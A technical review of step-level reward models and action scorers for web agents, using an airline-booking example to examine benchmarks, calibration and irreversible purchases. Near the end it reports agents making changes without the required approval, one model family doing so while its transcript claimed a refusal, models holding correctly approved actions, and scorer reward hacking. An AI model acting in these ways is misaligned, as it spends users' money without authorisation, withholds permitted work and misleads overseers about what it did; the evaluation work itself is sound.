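I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

D is the true outcome, and R is the model's internal representation of the attempt before it starts reasoning. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is at that point. The second term grows with the model's error rate Pₑ when Pₑ is below one half. The third term is how uncertain the outcome would still be even if someone knew every step label.

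This is why the method may teach little about bookings. If the confirmation page shows the wrong date, the model can detect the failure without checking any earlier step, so the first term is small. Fan and colleagues observed a similar shortcut in mathematics, where one base model kept improving at judging outcomes while its ability to find the first error peaked and then fell.

TIPS also reads the whole attempt, so it cannot directly score a click that the agent has only proposed. A developer could use it to label recorded attempts and then train an action scorer on those labels. The labels would be noisy, because the best model found the first error in only about half of the agent attempts.

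### A trained policy's own probabilities

Oh, Li and colleagues derive step scores without training a reward model. Many language models go through reinforcement learning after their initial training, which turns a reference policy π₀ into a new policy π. The training rewards good behaviour but penalises moving too far from π₀, with a constant β setting the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this trade-off satisfies:

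π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/β)

Taking logarithms gives A(s, a) = β · log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)), which they call the progress advantage. A click on the right date scores +0.69β if training raised its probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and a click on a wrong date scores −0.69β if training lowered its probability from 0.2 to 0.1.

Yuan and colleagues used the same ratio as a reward, but their method requires each action to have only one possible result. A proof by Oh, Li and colleagues shows that the ratio is still the advantage when results are random. For example, if the last cheap seat sells after the agent clicks, the score for that click does not change.

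The developer needs the probabilities from both policies, so the method works only with models whose providers publish both versions. The proof assumes that training found the best policy, but real training only approximates it. The score also depends on the reward used in that training, which may not have included a penalty for a wrong ticket. There are several ways to combine the scores of the tokens, the short pieces of text that make up an action. For each task, Oh, Li and colleagues chose the way that worked best, and a developer would need some labelled attempts to do the same.

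They report that their method outperforms dedicated reward models at choosing among eight finished attempts and at predicting failure. Choosing among proposed actions is a different test. A policy that misreads "next Friday" may assign a high probability to the wrong date, and a score computed from that policy could also be high for that date.

### Web-Shepherd's checklist

Kim and colleagues' PRM, Web-Shepherd, first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. For each proposed action, it reads the page, the earlier steps and the agent's stated reason, and writes a paragraph of feedback. It then gives each item on the checklist one of three verdicts:

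- "Yes" means that the proposed action or an earlier step fully satisfies the item.
- "In Progress" means that the agent has made meaningful partial progress on it.
- "No" means that the agent has not started the item, has not satisfied it, or has given too little evidence.

GPT-4o wrote the checklists in the training data, using the request and the expert's steps. The checklists are deliberately coarse, so that setting two search filters counts as one item and the order of the clicks matters less. Web-Shepherd learned to write both the checklists and the verdicts through next-token prediction.

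The score uses the probabilities of the verdicts. For a checklist with L items, it is:

r(o, a) = (1/L) Σ [P("Yes") + ½P("In Progress")]

Web-Shepherd writes five responses and averages their scores. Using probabilities instead of the chosen words makes the scores finer, so fewer actions tie.

Suppose the agent is on the summary page, but the flight is for the wrong day. The agent proposes two actions, "Buy" and "Change flight". The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation, and are listed with "Yes" first and "In Progress" second.

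| Checklist item | "Buy" | Item score | "Change flight" | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the right route and date | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Select the requested flight | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Enter passenger and card details | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Complete the purchase | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00, 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | | **0.54** | | **0.46** |

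"Buy" wins even though the verdicts correctly show that the date and flight are probably wrong, because the average lets progress on the last item make up for a fatal error in the first two. If the model scored the last item 0.05 because the ticket is wrong, "Buy" would fall to 0.35 and lose. Instead of relying on the model to do this, a developer can check the items separately before a purchase and block "Buy" unless every item except the payment is almost certainly complete.

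The checklist can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that Web-Shepherd sometimes invents subgoals, such as using a filter on a site that has none. Another common error was misjudging what an action would do, for example by giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the right button.

### WebArbiter's principles

Zhang and colleagues object that a fixed checklist can reward the appearance of progress. In one of their examples, an agent must reply to a particular merge request (a proposed change to a software project). Web-Shepherd preferred opening one of the visible requests, without evidence that it was the right one. Their own model, WebArbiter, preferred searching for the right one first. They chose this example as an illustration, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

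WebArbiter compares two proposed actions at a time. It summarises the current page, writes principles for judging this particular choice and weights them, then names the action that better satisfies them. On the summary page with the wrong date, it might give most weight to matching the traveller's request and choose "Change flight".

Zhang and colleagues trained it on the WebPRM Collection in two stages:

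- In the first stage, OpenAI's o3 model wrote principles and comparisons for 10,000 pairs of actions, and WebArbiter learned to reproduce them.
- In the second, WebArbiter wrote its own comparisons for the remaining pairs, about 20,000. It received a reward of +1 for naming the right action and −1 for naming the wrong one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

To test the principles, they trained a version that learned ordinary explanations instead in the first stage. They measured how often each version preferred the right action to all four wrong ones, averaged over four sets of tasks. Removing the principles lowered this average from 74.6% to 55.2%. On Mind2Web, whose websites supplied the training data, the version without principles did better, at 94.3% against 89.5%. On WorkArena, which covers office software, removing the principles lowered the score from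 70.2% to 44.6%. Principles therefore seem to help mainly on unfamiliar sites, where a booking agent most needs a reliable scorer.

Two of WebArbiter's failures are relevant to purchases. In one, it preferred hovering over a link to clicking it because hovering seemed safer, although hovering did nothing. In the other, the agent described its action as clicking "Set status" but gave the number of a different element on the page. WebArbiter relied on the description and approved the click. In a purchase, the agent could likewise describe the right ticket but buy another. Ordinary software can reduce this risk by looking up the element's number and showing the scorer which element the agent would click.

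### Scores, comparisons and resulting pages

Web-Shepherd scores each action separately, while WebArbiter only compares two actions and picks the better one. To choose among five proposals, WebArbiter runs a knockout tournament of four comparisons. Winning only means that an action ranked above the other proposals, so it may still book the wrong ticket. The developer can add "stop and ask the traveller" as a sixth proposal, but WebArbiter then has to judge correctly when stopping is better.

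A model trained only on pairs of actions may not produce scores that can be meaningfully compared with a minimum. The common Bradley–Terry method sets the probability that action a is better than action b to 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). Adding 10 to both scores leaves this probability unchanged, so training doesn't determine how high a score must be for an action to be acceptable. Kim and colleagues trained a version of Web-Shepherd this way on the same data as the original, and it ranked actions less accurately, especially on unfamiliar sites.

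Web-Shepherd's scores have a fixed scale, but they measure how much of the task is complete. A correct click on the calendar might make partial progress on one item out of four and score only 0.125. A minimum score makes sense at the commit step, where nearly everything should be complete. "Buy" might score about 0.95 with the right ticket, compared with 0.54 with the wrong ticket in the example above. A minimum of 0.9 would therefore block the wrong purchase, even though "Buy" ranked first.

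The developer also has to decide whether to score the proposed action or the page it leads to. If only the last step earns a reward, the Q-value of an earlier action is the average value of the pages it could lead to, weighted by how likely each page is. Suppose a click on a flight has a 90% chance of reaching a page worth 0.8 and a 10% chance of reaching a "sold out" page worth 0.3. The click's Q-value is then 0.75. Someone who scores the resulting page does not have to predict which of the two will appear.

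Scoring the page that results from an action is easier when the agent can go back. Scoring the resulting page would have prevented WebArbiter's mistake about hovering, because the unchanged page would have shown that hovering did nothing. For "Buy", only the proposed action can be scored before the purchase takes effect, but the summary page already shows most of the information the scorer needs.

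### Choices for actions that cannot be undone

Demonstrations are the safest place to start, because the developer can collect wrong purchases as proposals that nobody executes. The missing examples of bad summary pages are also easy to make. If an expert reached a summary page for a flight on 12 June, the developer can keep the page and change the request to 13 June, so that "Buy" becomes a rejected action. These examples are artificial, so they should supplement real mistakes from recorded attempts.

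Recorded attempts are more useful when the size of a loss matters. A model trained like AgentPRM predicts expected reward, so the developer can assign +1 to a right purchase, −1 to a wrong one and 0 to stopping. If "Buy" has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.4, and buying beats stopping. At 40%, it is −0.2, and the agent should stop. If a company already has records of thousands of bookings, including bad ones, it can train such a model without buying more tickets. Otherwise, it would have to buy tickets, some of them wrong, to get the training data.

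The progress advantage suits a first prototype built on an open model, because it needs no new labels for training. It is a weak basis for approving purchases until the developer has checked it against real outcomes.

WebArbiter's comparisons suit steps the agent can undo, where picking a slightly worse action does little harm. At the commit step, the agent needs a scorer that can reject every proposal. Web-Shepherd's separate verdicts help there because they show which part of the request the ticket fails to match, so the agent can fix that part before it spends any money.

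## Testing whether step scores can be trusted

A developer can test an action scorer without running an agent on a live website. Usually, the developer gives the scorer a recorded page with one right action and several wrong ones, and checks how it ranks them. The result depends heavily on how the developer counts mistakes and which websites the pages come from.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose the traveller wants to fly on 12 June, and a scorer rates five proposed actions on the calendar page.

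| Proposed action | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Click 13 June | 0.62 | 1 |
| Click 12 June (right) | 0.58 | 2 |
| Open the next month | 0.31 | 3 |
| Scroll down | 0.20 | 4 |
| Press "Search" | 0.12 | 5 |

The scorer narrowly prefers the wrong date. Five common measures treat this mistake differently:

- Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the rank of the right action. This page contributes ½.
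- Step accuracy is the share of pages on which the right action ranks first. This page counts as 0.
- Best-of-N accuracy requires the right action to beat every alternative. With the same five candidates it equals step accuracy, so this page again counts as 0.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons between the right action and a wrong one that the right action wins. Here it wins three out of four.
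- Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the right action ranks first on every page. One mistake on the calendar makes the whole booking a failure.

If the scorer ranks the right action first on eight of the booking's ten pages and second on the other two, its pairwise accuracy is 95%, its mean reciprocal rank is 0.90, its step accuracy is 80%, and its trajectory accuracy for this task is 0.

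Pairwise accuracy overstates how well a scorer chooses actions, because the agent executes only the top-ranked one. If the scorer prefers an action with the wrong date, ranking the right action above three easy alternatives doesn't help. Guessing also scores 50% on pairs but only 20% when picking the best of five. A scorer with 90% pairwise accuracy could pick the right action on anywhere from 60% of pages, if it loses one comparison on each page it gets wrong, to 90%, if it loses all four. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 were almost level on pairs, at 82.6% and 82.1%, but GPT-5 led by 65.5% to 56.9% when the right action had to beat all four alternatives.

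### The twenty tasks behind a score of 85%

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench to test Web-Shepherd and its competitors. It contains 776 pages from 220 tasks. Each page comes with an expert's action and four wrong ones proposed by GPT-4o mini and two Qwen models. Most pages come from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. The rest come from WebArena, a set of self-hosted sites that includes a shop, a forum and a copy of the software platform GitLab.

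| Scorer | Trajectory accuracy, Mind2Web | Trajectory accuracy, WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B with the benchmark's checklist | 51 to 61% | 85% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B with its own checklist | 39 to 50% | 80% |
| GPT-4o with the benchmark's checklist | 5 to 12% | 15% |

The Mind2Web ranges cover three groups of tasks. The second row is more realistic because a traveller's request doesn't come with a reference checklist.

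Web-Shepherd's 85% on WebArena appears to rest on only 20 tasks. Every WebArena figure is a multiple of 5%, and the Mind2Web percentages fit groups of 40, 39 and 121 tasks, which leaves 20 of the 220 for WebArena. Web-Shepherd would then have ranked the right action first on every page in 17 of the 20 tasks, and on 66 of 69 pages overall. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. The tasks are also short, at about 3.5 pages each. At the same accuracy per page, Web-Shepherd would rank the right action first at every step of a ten-step booking only 64% of the time.

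### Unfamiliar websites

Zhang and colleagues built a larger test, WebPRMBench, with 1,150 pages. They took the right actions from recorded successful attempts, which annotators shortened if they contained detours, and drew the four wrong actions on each page from a wider range of models. AssistantBench supplies open-ended tasks on real websites, and WorkArena supplies tasks in office software. The table shows best-of-five accuracy.

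| Source of the pages | Pages | WebArbiter-7B | GPT-5 | Web-Shepherd 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 707 | 89.5% | 62.4% | 73.7% |
| WebArena | 201 | 68.7% | 71.6% | 43.9% |
| AssistantBench | 30 | 70.0% | 63.3% | 30.0% |
| WorkArena | 212 | 70.2% | 64.6% | 25.5% |
| Average of the four | | 74.6% | 65.5% | 43.3% |

On WorkArena, Web-Shepherd scores barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Harder pages probably don't explain this, because GPT-5 does about as well on WorkArena as on Mind2Web. Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter were both trained on Mind2Web's websites, and both do much worse on other sites. Much of what they learned seems to apply only to sites like those in their training data.

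The average doesn't fully show this because it includes the familiar sites and gives the 30 AssistantBench pages the same weight as the 707 Mind2Web pages. Without Mind2Web, WebArbiter's lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 9.1 points to 3.1.

Web-Shepherd's two results on WebArena are also hard to reconcile. It ranked the right action first on 96% of pages in its makers' benchmark, but on only 44% in a benchmark from the makers of a competing model. The first test was small and supplied a checklist, and the wrong actions came from different models, which may explain some of the gap. Neither number is a safe estimate of how the scorer would do on an airline's site.

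### Results with models from 2026

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on WebPRMBench in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, leaving out Mind2Web because it overlaps with the scorers' training data. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 68.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 65.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 64.5%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-5 on the same pages. A newer general model was not automatically a better scorer, although the three newer models tested are not the strongest of 2026.

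Small open models have improved more. Without training as a scorer, Qwen2.5-7B reached 44.0% and the later Qwen3.5-9B reached 64.0%. Training Qwen3.5-9B on 10,000 of WebArbiter's examples added less than one percentage point, while training it on about the same number of Peng and colleagues' own examples raised its score to 68.3%.

They blame the older examples. Only 24% of WebArbiter's training pairs compared two actions of the same kind on real page elements, such as clicks on two different dates. In the other pairs, a scorer could often spot the wrong action by a superficial sign, such as a click on an element that did not exist. They also checked 100 of the "wrong" actions by hand and found that 30 were valid, compared with 12 of 100 in their own data. This audit covered training data. WebPRMBench had an additional manual review, but any valid actions still labeled wrong in it would lower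 the results of good scorers.

Giving the scorer a prediction of each action's result can also help on unfamiliar sites. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trained a world model to write descriptions that distinguish each action's result from those of its alternatives. Adding these descriptions raised a Qwen2.5-7B scorer from 55.8% to 72.7% on the full benchmark. The world model was trained on WebArena, so the rise on WorkArena, from 52.9% to 62.3%, is better evidence of transfer.

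Outside web navigation, *ToolPRMBench* (2026) applies the same kind of test to agents that call software functions, with one decision per test case.

### From one step to ten

If WebArbiter picked the right action 74.6% of the time at each of ten independent steps, it would get the whole booking right 0.746¹⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. The independence assumption is roughly right for WebRewardBench. On its largest group of tasks, Web-Shepherd's step accuracy was 85.9% and the average task had 3.4 pages, which predicts a trajectory accuracy of about 59%, close to the measured 61%.

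Agents nevertheless succeed far more often than 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o succeeded 47% of the time on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks, when WebArbiter chose among its proposals. Many wrong steps do no lasting harm, since an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it. A live page may also offer several good actions, whereas the benchmark's makers tried to remove every good action but one. And when all five proposals are right, the scorer will pick a right one whichever it chooses.

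A purchase removes the first of these advantages at the step where it matters most. If the agent repairs half of the scorer's mistakes in the first nine steps of the booking, its chance of success rises from 5% to 22%. If it repairs all of them, the chance is still only 75%, because a mistake at the tenth step cannot be repaired. The scorer's accuracy at the commit step therefore limits how often a booking agent can succeed, and a benchmark average is a poor measure of that accuracy.

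### Three kinds of error

Kim and colleagues examined Web-Shepherd's scores on 30 successful and 30 failed attempts. Scores rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures, so a flat curve could warn of failure before the agent reaches the summary page. They also found that Web-Shepherd's three most frequent errors were wrong predictions of what actions would do, made-up checklist items, and misreadings of the current page. The misreadings often happened because it missed the effect of an earlier action, and they led the agent to repeat steps.

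All three errors become more serious near a purchase. A scorer that misjudges effects may rate "Continue" as harmless on a site where that button charges the card. One that misses an earlier action may give a high score to clicking "Buy" again when the confirmation page is slow, and the traveller ends up with two tickets. A scorer that invents a requirement is more likely to block a good purchase, but it could also lead the agent to pay for an extra that nobody requested.

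### Weighting errors by whether they can be undone

WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench count endorsing a wrong purchase the same as endorsing a pointless scroll. Suppose scorer A makes five mistakes on 100 pages, each time endorsing a pointless scroll, while scorer B makes three, each time endorsing a wrong purchase. B has the higher step accuracy, but users should prefer A because its mistakes don't spend their money.

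*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (2024) marked critical actions, such as "Buy Now" in the WebShop store, by hand in three benchmarks so that a detector could check them before execution.

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) is the nearest thing to a weighted benchmark. It describes 106 workplace situations in which an agent is about to act, for example by issuing a debt notice, and a model has to decide whether to proceed or hold the action for review. A secondary score weights each mistake by 1, 2 or 4 according to how hard the action is to undo. The main ranking doesn't use these weights, and even a weight of 4 would be far too low for wrongly buying a $340 ticket, compared with a wasted click.

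Across 30 combinations of models and settings, the models approved 1.0% of the actions they should have held, and held 28.1% of the actions they should have approved. Every model refused a credit increase whose fairness checks were complete and signed. These rates depend on the labels. If the labels come from the majority view of three other raters, wrong approvals fall to 0.4% and wrong holds rise to 41.1%. The situations are also written descriptions that lay out the evidence, whereas a scorer on a live page would first have to find it.

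*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) weights damage by severity, but it tests agents instead of scorers. The method compares a company database before and after each run, and assigns a dollar value to the damage where the records contain prices. In one task that required a board's approval for a change, Claude Opus 4.6 made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

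### A test for commit steps

Testing a scorer on purchases starts with marking the commit steps. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions by whether their effects can be exactly reversed, can be compensated for, are difficult to recover from, or are irreversible. They warn that having an undo command does not make an action safe. Khurdi adds that resetting a database field does not make up for a missing approval.

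The wrong purchases in the test cases should be near misses, because a scorer can reject an absurd action without understanding the request. Peng and colleagues generate such errors automatically, for example by choosing 25 February instead of 28 January in an airline's calendar. To make "Buy" the wrong action, the tester can edit the request, as in the artificial training examples, by changing the date, the airport or the number of passengers. Some cases should show a ticket that the agent has already bought. Others should offer no acceptable action. Neither web benchmark includes such cases, because every page in them has a right answer.

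At the commit steps, the tester then measures the share of wrong purchases that the scorer approves and the share of right purchases that it blocks. Small samples are especially misleading for the first rate. If a scorer approves none of 50 wrong purchases, its true error rate could still be about 6%. Finding no errors in n independent cases rules out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 wrong purchases with none approved.

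The share of purchased tickets that are wrong depends on the agent as well as on these two rates. Suppose a scorer approves 90% of right purchases and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent reaches the summary page with the right flight 80% of the time, 1.4% of the tickets it buys will be wrong. If it does so only 34% of the time, 10% will be wrong. The tester should therefore record how often the agent reaches that page with the right flight.

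Calibration also needs a separate check at the commit steps. A scorer is calibrated if, for example, actions with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Suppose 1,000 actions receive that score, of which 900 are harmless clicks and 100 are purchases. If 828 of the clicks and 72 of the purchases are right, the scorer is perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident about purchases, which are right only 72% of the time. Web-Shepherd's score measures progress through a checklist, so a tester would first have to convert it to a probability by recording how often purchases at each score are right, then check those probabilities on new cases. WebArbiter gives only a preference, so a tester could run the comparison between "Buy" and stopping several times and treat the share of runs that favor "Buy" as a score to calibrate.

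Finally, the tester should repeat everything on websites that were not used to train the scorer or choose its minimum score. New tasks on familiar sites are not enough, as the fall from Mind2Web to WorkArena shows. Web-Shepherd also samples its written judgements at random, so each case needs several runs. When testing a running agent in a sandbox, the tester should check the database as well as the transcript, because Khurdi found one family of models that made the forbidden change while reporting a refusal in the transcript.

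## Picking each action before it is executed

A scorer that does well on recorded pages can be put to work in a running agent. The procedure is best-of-N over actions, repeated at every step:

1. The agent reads the current page.
2. The policy proposes N possible actions.
3. The scorer rates each proposal, given the request, the page and the earlier steps.
4. The agent executes the proposal with the highest score and discards the others.
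5. The website responds, and the agent starts again from the new page until it finishes or runs out of steps.

The scorer is useful only if the proposed actions differ. Kim and colleagues sample 20 responses from the policy at each step and keep the five most frequent actions. The extra samples help to find unusual actions. If only 5% of the policy's responses click the right date, five responses include that click 23% of the time, and 20 responses include it 64% of the time. The scorer evaluates the click only if it is also among the five most frequent actions. If two actions get the same score, the agent executes the one that the policy proposed more often.

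According to *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), selection cannot make the agent do worse on average if the chosen actions have an average advantage of at least zero. On the calendar page, the correct click has an advantage of +0.2 and the wrong one −0.4, so the unaided policy, which clicks correctly two-thirds of the time, averages zero. If selection raises the share of correct clicks to 90%, the average becomes 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.4 = +0.14. The condition applies to the average over all the pages the agent visits, so a scorer can meet it and still choose worse than the unaided policy at the purchase.

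The scorer in *Best-of-Q* (2026) is a small model trained on recorded attempts to estimate the Q-value directly. It ranks the actions that a larger model proposes.

### The knockout tournament

WebArbiter compares two proposals at a time, so Zhang and colleagues use a knockout tournament to choose one of five. On the calendar page, "click 12 June" might beat "click 13 June", while "press Search" beats "scroll down". "Click 12 June" might then beat "press Search" and, in the last comparison, "open the next month". Each comparison eliminates one proposal, so choosing one of five always takes four comparisons.

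| Method | Scorer calls for N proposals | N = 5 | Ten-step booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each proposal | N | 5 | 50 |
| Knockout tournament | N − 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Compare every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 10 | 100 |
| Show the scorer the whole list | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The methods differ in how much compute they use to score candidate actions. Web-Shepherd generates five responses for each rating, or 25 per step. Bhandari and colleagues show the scorer the whole list of candidates at once, because they found tournaments too expensive even in small experiments.

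The benchmarks require the right action to beat all four alternatives, but in a balanced tournament bracket it has to win at most three comparisons. If each comparison is right 89% of the time and errors are independent, it wins three in a row 70% of the time and four in a row 63% of the time. However, the result can depend on the bracket. If the scorer picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, the winner is whichever action is left out of the first comparison.

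### Results on WebArena-Lite

Kim and colleagues tested selection on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, with five proposals per step. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Scorer | GPT-4o mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.6% | 39.4% |

With Web-Shepherd 8B, GPT-4o mini completed 18 more tasks than it did alone and overtook the unaided GPT-4o. GPT-4o completed 13 more tasks with Web-Shepherd 8B than without it. If we treat the two GPT-4o runs as independent samples, that gain is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be partly luck.

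A poor scorer can make an agent complete fewer tasks. GPT-4o completed eight fewer when GPT-4o mini chose its actions, probably because the weaker model overruled good choices. GPT-4o mini's own success rate also fell, to 15.8%, when it scored its own actions without a checklist. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o with the same prompted scorer and reported a slight rise, from 31.9% to 33.0%, which still gives developers little reason to use it.

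Even a good scorer can lower the success rate of a policy that is already doing well. On the GitLab tasks, GPT-4o completed 18 of 32 alone but 15 with Web-Shepherd 8B. Zhang and colleagues point out that there are often several ways to get the same result in GitLab, which a checklist handles badly.

The reported gains for WebArbiter-7B are larger, but they come from an average that weights the five sites equally, whereas Kim and colleagues weight every task equally. By the site average, WebArbiter raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 23.5% to 40.5% and GPT-4o's from 31.9% to 47.0%. With Web-Shepherd 8B, the two models reached 34.3% and 40.7%.

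WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd also seem to have been tested on slightly different sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues copied the results for Web-Shepherd and the unaided policies from the earlier paper, where the percentages are consistent with a total of 165 tasks. WebArbiter's percentages are consistent with only 155, of which it completed 63 with GPT-4o mini and 72 with GPT-4o. If it had failed all ten missing tasks, its success rates with every task weighted equally would be 38.2% and 43.6%, still above Web-Shepherd's 34.6% and 39.4%.

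The software around the policy matters as much as the scorer. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, GPT-4o alone completed 13.9% of the WebArena-Lite tasks, less than half its success rate in the earlier tests. Ranking five of its own proposed actions raised this to 21.8%, and adding predictions of each action's result raised it to 28.5%. In Kim and colleagues' setup, GPT-4o scored above 28.5% without any selection. Some of the gain from selection may therefore come from correcting mistakes that a better setup would prevent.

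### Gains with newer policies

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024. Bhandari and colleagues tested two newer open models, from 2026, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Two other models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each served as the scorer, and the table averages the results from the two scorers.

| Policy | Unaided | Four proposals | Eight proposals |
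|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

With two proposals, the results were close to those of the unaided policy.

These gains of 3.4 to 7.7 percentage points are smaller than Web-Shepherd's 7.9 and 10.9, but newer policies also fail less often, so there are fewer failures to fix. Selection removed 10 to 17% of the failures here, compared with 11 to 14% for Web-Shepherd 8B on WebArena-Lite. The benefit has not shrunk by that measure, although command-line tasks are a poor substitute for websites.

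More seriously, both scorers are stronger than the policies they helped. In public tests with different agent software, Kimi K3 completes about 88% of these tasks by itself, so a developer who can consult it at every step would probably get better results by letting it act. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the strongest policies would gain, since no stronger model is available to choose their actions.

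### Phone apps and the number of proposals

*GUI-SHEPHERD* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM for phone apps on 52,000 actions that people had marked as right or wrong. The paper also used the PRM as a training reward, but using it as a run-time verifier doesn't change the policy. The policy proposes three actions, and the agent executes the one that the PRM scores as most likely to be right. On the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld, which run on simulated phones, this raised a 7B model's success rate from 32.8% to 37.9%, a gain of about six tasks.

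Chen and colleagues also varied the source of the labels. In this comparison, a scorer trained on human labels raised the success rate to 36.2%, while the rate with scorers trained on GPT-4o's labels was 33.6% or 34.4%, depending on the prompt. This order is expected, but the gap between the best and the worst is only about three tasks.

They then measured how often the chosen action exactly matched a recorded one in AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks.

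| Who ranks the proposals | Number of proposals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 62.3% |
| The policy itself | 3 | 64.8% |
| GUI-Shepherd | 3 | 65.2% |
| GUI-Shepherd | 5 | 65.8% |
| GUI-Shepherd | 8 | 65.9% |
| GUI-Shepherd | 16 | 65.9% |

Five proposals were enough to get nearly all of the gain. The trained scorer also added little here. With three proposals, it beat the policy's own ranking by only 0.4 points, though Chen and colleagues call its advantage substantial. They did not test the policy as its own scorer on AndroidWorld, where mistakes can build up over a whole task.

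### Revising one action

The agent can also improve a single proposal. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, the policy proposes one action and Web-Shepherd scores it. If the score is lower than the previous step's, the policy receives the written feedback, without the score, and rewrites the action. It can do this up to twice, as long as the score keeps rising. The agent then executes the version with the highest score.

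On WebArena-Lite, this raised GPT-4o mini's score from 23.6% to 26.7% with Web-Shepherd 3B and to 27.9% with the 8B version. The improvement is less than half the gain from choosing among five proposals, but each step needs at most three proposals and three ratings.

The rule for starting a revision is risky when the next action is a purchase. In the earlier checklist example, pressing "Buy" on the wrong ticket scored 0.54. If typing in the card details had scored 0.45, the purchase's higher score would look like progress and the agent would not reconsider it. A developer could fix this by requiring a review at every commit step, regardless of the previous score.

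### The cost of scoring

Kim and colleagues built Web-Shepherd partly because prompting a large model at every step is expensive. They estimate that a tree search with GPT-4o on WebArena's 812 tasks would cost about $14,000, or $17 per task. Scoring 1,000 test cases cost $4.67 with Web-Shepherd 3B, $43.57 with GPT-4o mini and $435.74 with GPT-4o. They give no figure for the 8B model, which had the best success rates.

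The Web-Shepherd cost figure assumes a rented graphics processor at $1.19 an hour that is always busy. A developer whose agent books a few flights a day would pay mostly for idle time. The commercial models' prices are from 2025.

If each test case corresponds to one step, scoring the whole booking costs about 5 cents with Web-Shepherd 3B and $4.36 with GPT-4o. Both are much less than the $340 lost on a wasted ticket. It makes sense to use a cheap scorer, or none, for clicks that the agent can undo, and the most accurate scorer available for "Buy". Bhandari and colleagues suggest selecting actions at only a few steps to save computation, but have not tested this.

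Generating the extra proposals also costs money and takes time. In the experiments, selection needed 3.6 to 8.7 times as much generated text as the unaided policy, even though the agent finished in 37 to 51% fewer steps. With Qwen3.6-35B, the share of attempts that hit the eight-hour limit rose from 2.0% to 4.4% with eight proposals. An airline's booking session lasts minutes, so a slow agent could lose the seat or the fare while the scorer is still working.

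### When selection fails

Even a perfect scorer can pick a right action only if the proposals include one. If the five proposals include a right action on 95% of pages, and a ten-step booking needs a right action at every step, the agent completes about 60% of bookings (0.95¹⁰).

A larger set of proposals also gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each wrong action has a 5% chance of scoring higher than the right one, independently of the others. At least one wrong action will then outscore the right one 19% of the time if there are four wrong actions, and 54% of the time if there are 15. As the policy proposes more actions, the highest-scoring one tends more often to be one that the scorer overrates. This is a form of reward hacking, even though nobody has trained the policy to do it.

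The experiments show little sign of serious damage at the sizes tested. K2-Horizon did slightly worse with eight proposals than with four, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Kim and colleagues looked for the problem by comparing the score of each attempt's last action with the average of its earlier scores. Attempts with a relatively high final score succeeded more often when Web-Shepherd 3B did the scoring, but not when GPT-4o mini did.

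The top-ranked proposal can also be bad. If the summary page shows the wrong flight and all five proposals are ways of paying for it, the agent pays unless the developer has given it a way to reject them all.

### Success rates and mistaken purchases

The web experiments measured how many tasks the agents completed. They ran on test sites that the researchers could reset, and ordering the wrong item counted no worse than giving up. Suppose one agent completes 35% of bookings, buys a wrong ticket in 5% and gives up on the rest, while another completes 40% and buys a wrong ticket in 60%. The second agent has the higher success rate, but if a correct booking earns +1, a wrong ticket −1 and giving up 0, its average reward is −0.20, compared with +0.30 for the first.

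The closest available evidence on harm comes from Bhandari and colleagues, who recorded how each attempt ended. Choosing among four proposals raised K2-Horizon's success rate by 4.6 points but only reduced its wrong submissions from 20.2% to 19.5% of attempts. With eight proposals, wrong submissions rose to 20.9%. Most of the gain in success came from attempts that would otherwise have run out of room for text or ended in an error. With eight proposals, Qwen3.6-35B's wrong submissions fell from 44.9% to 34.6% of attempts.

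The scorers' preferences may explain part of this. They were told to pick the action most likely to make genuine progress, and they chose actions that edited files or ran tests more often than chance, and read-only actions less often. That helps an agent that keeps investigating and never finishes. On a summary page, the same preference could lead them to choose "Buy" over opening the fare conditions.

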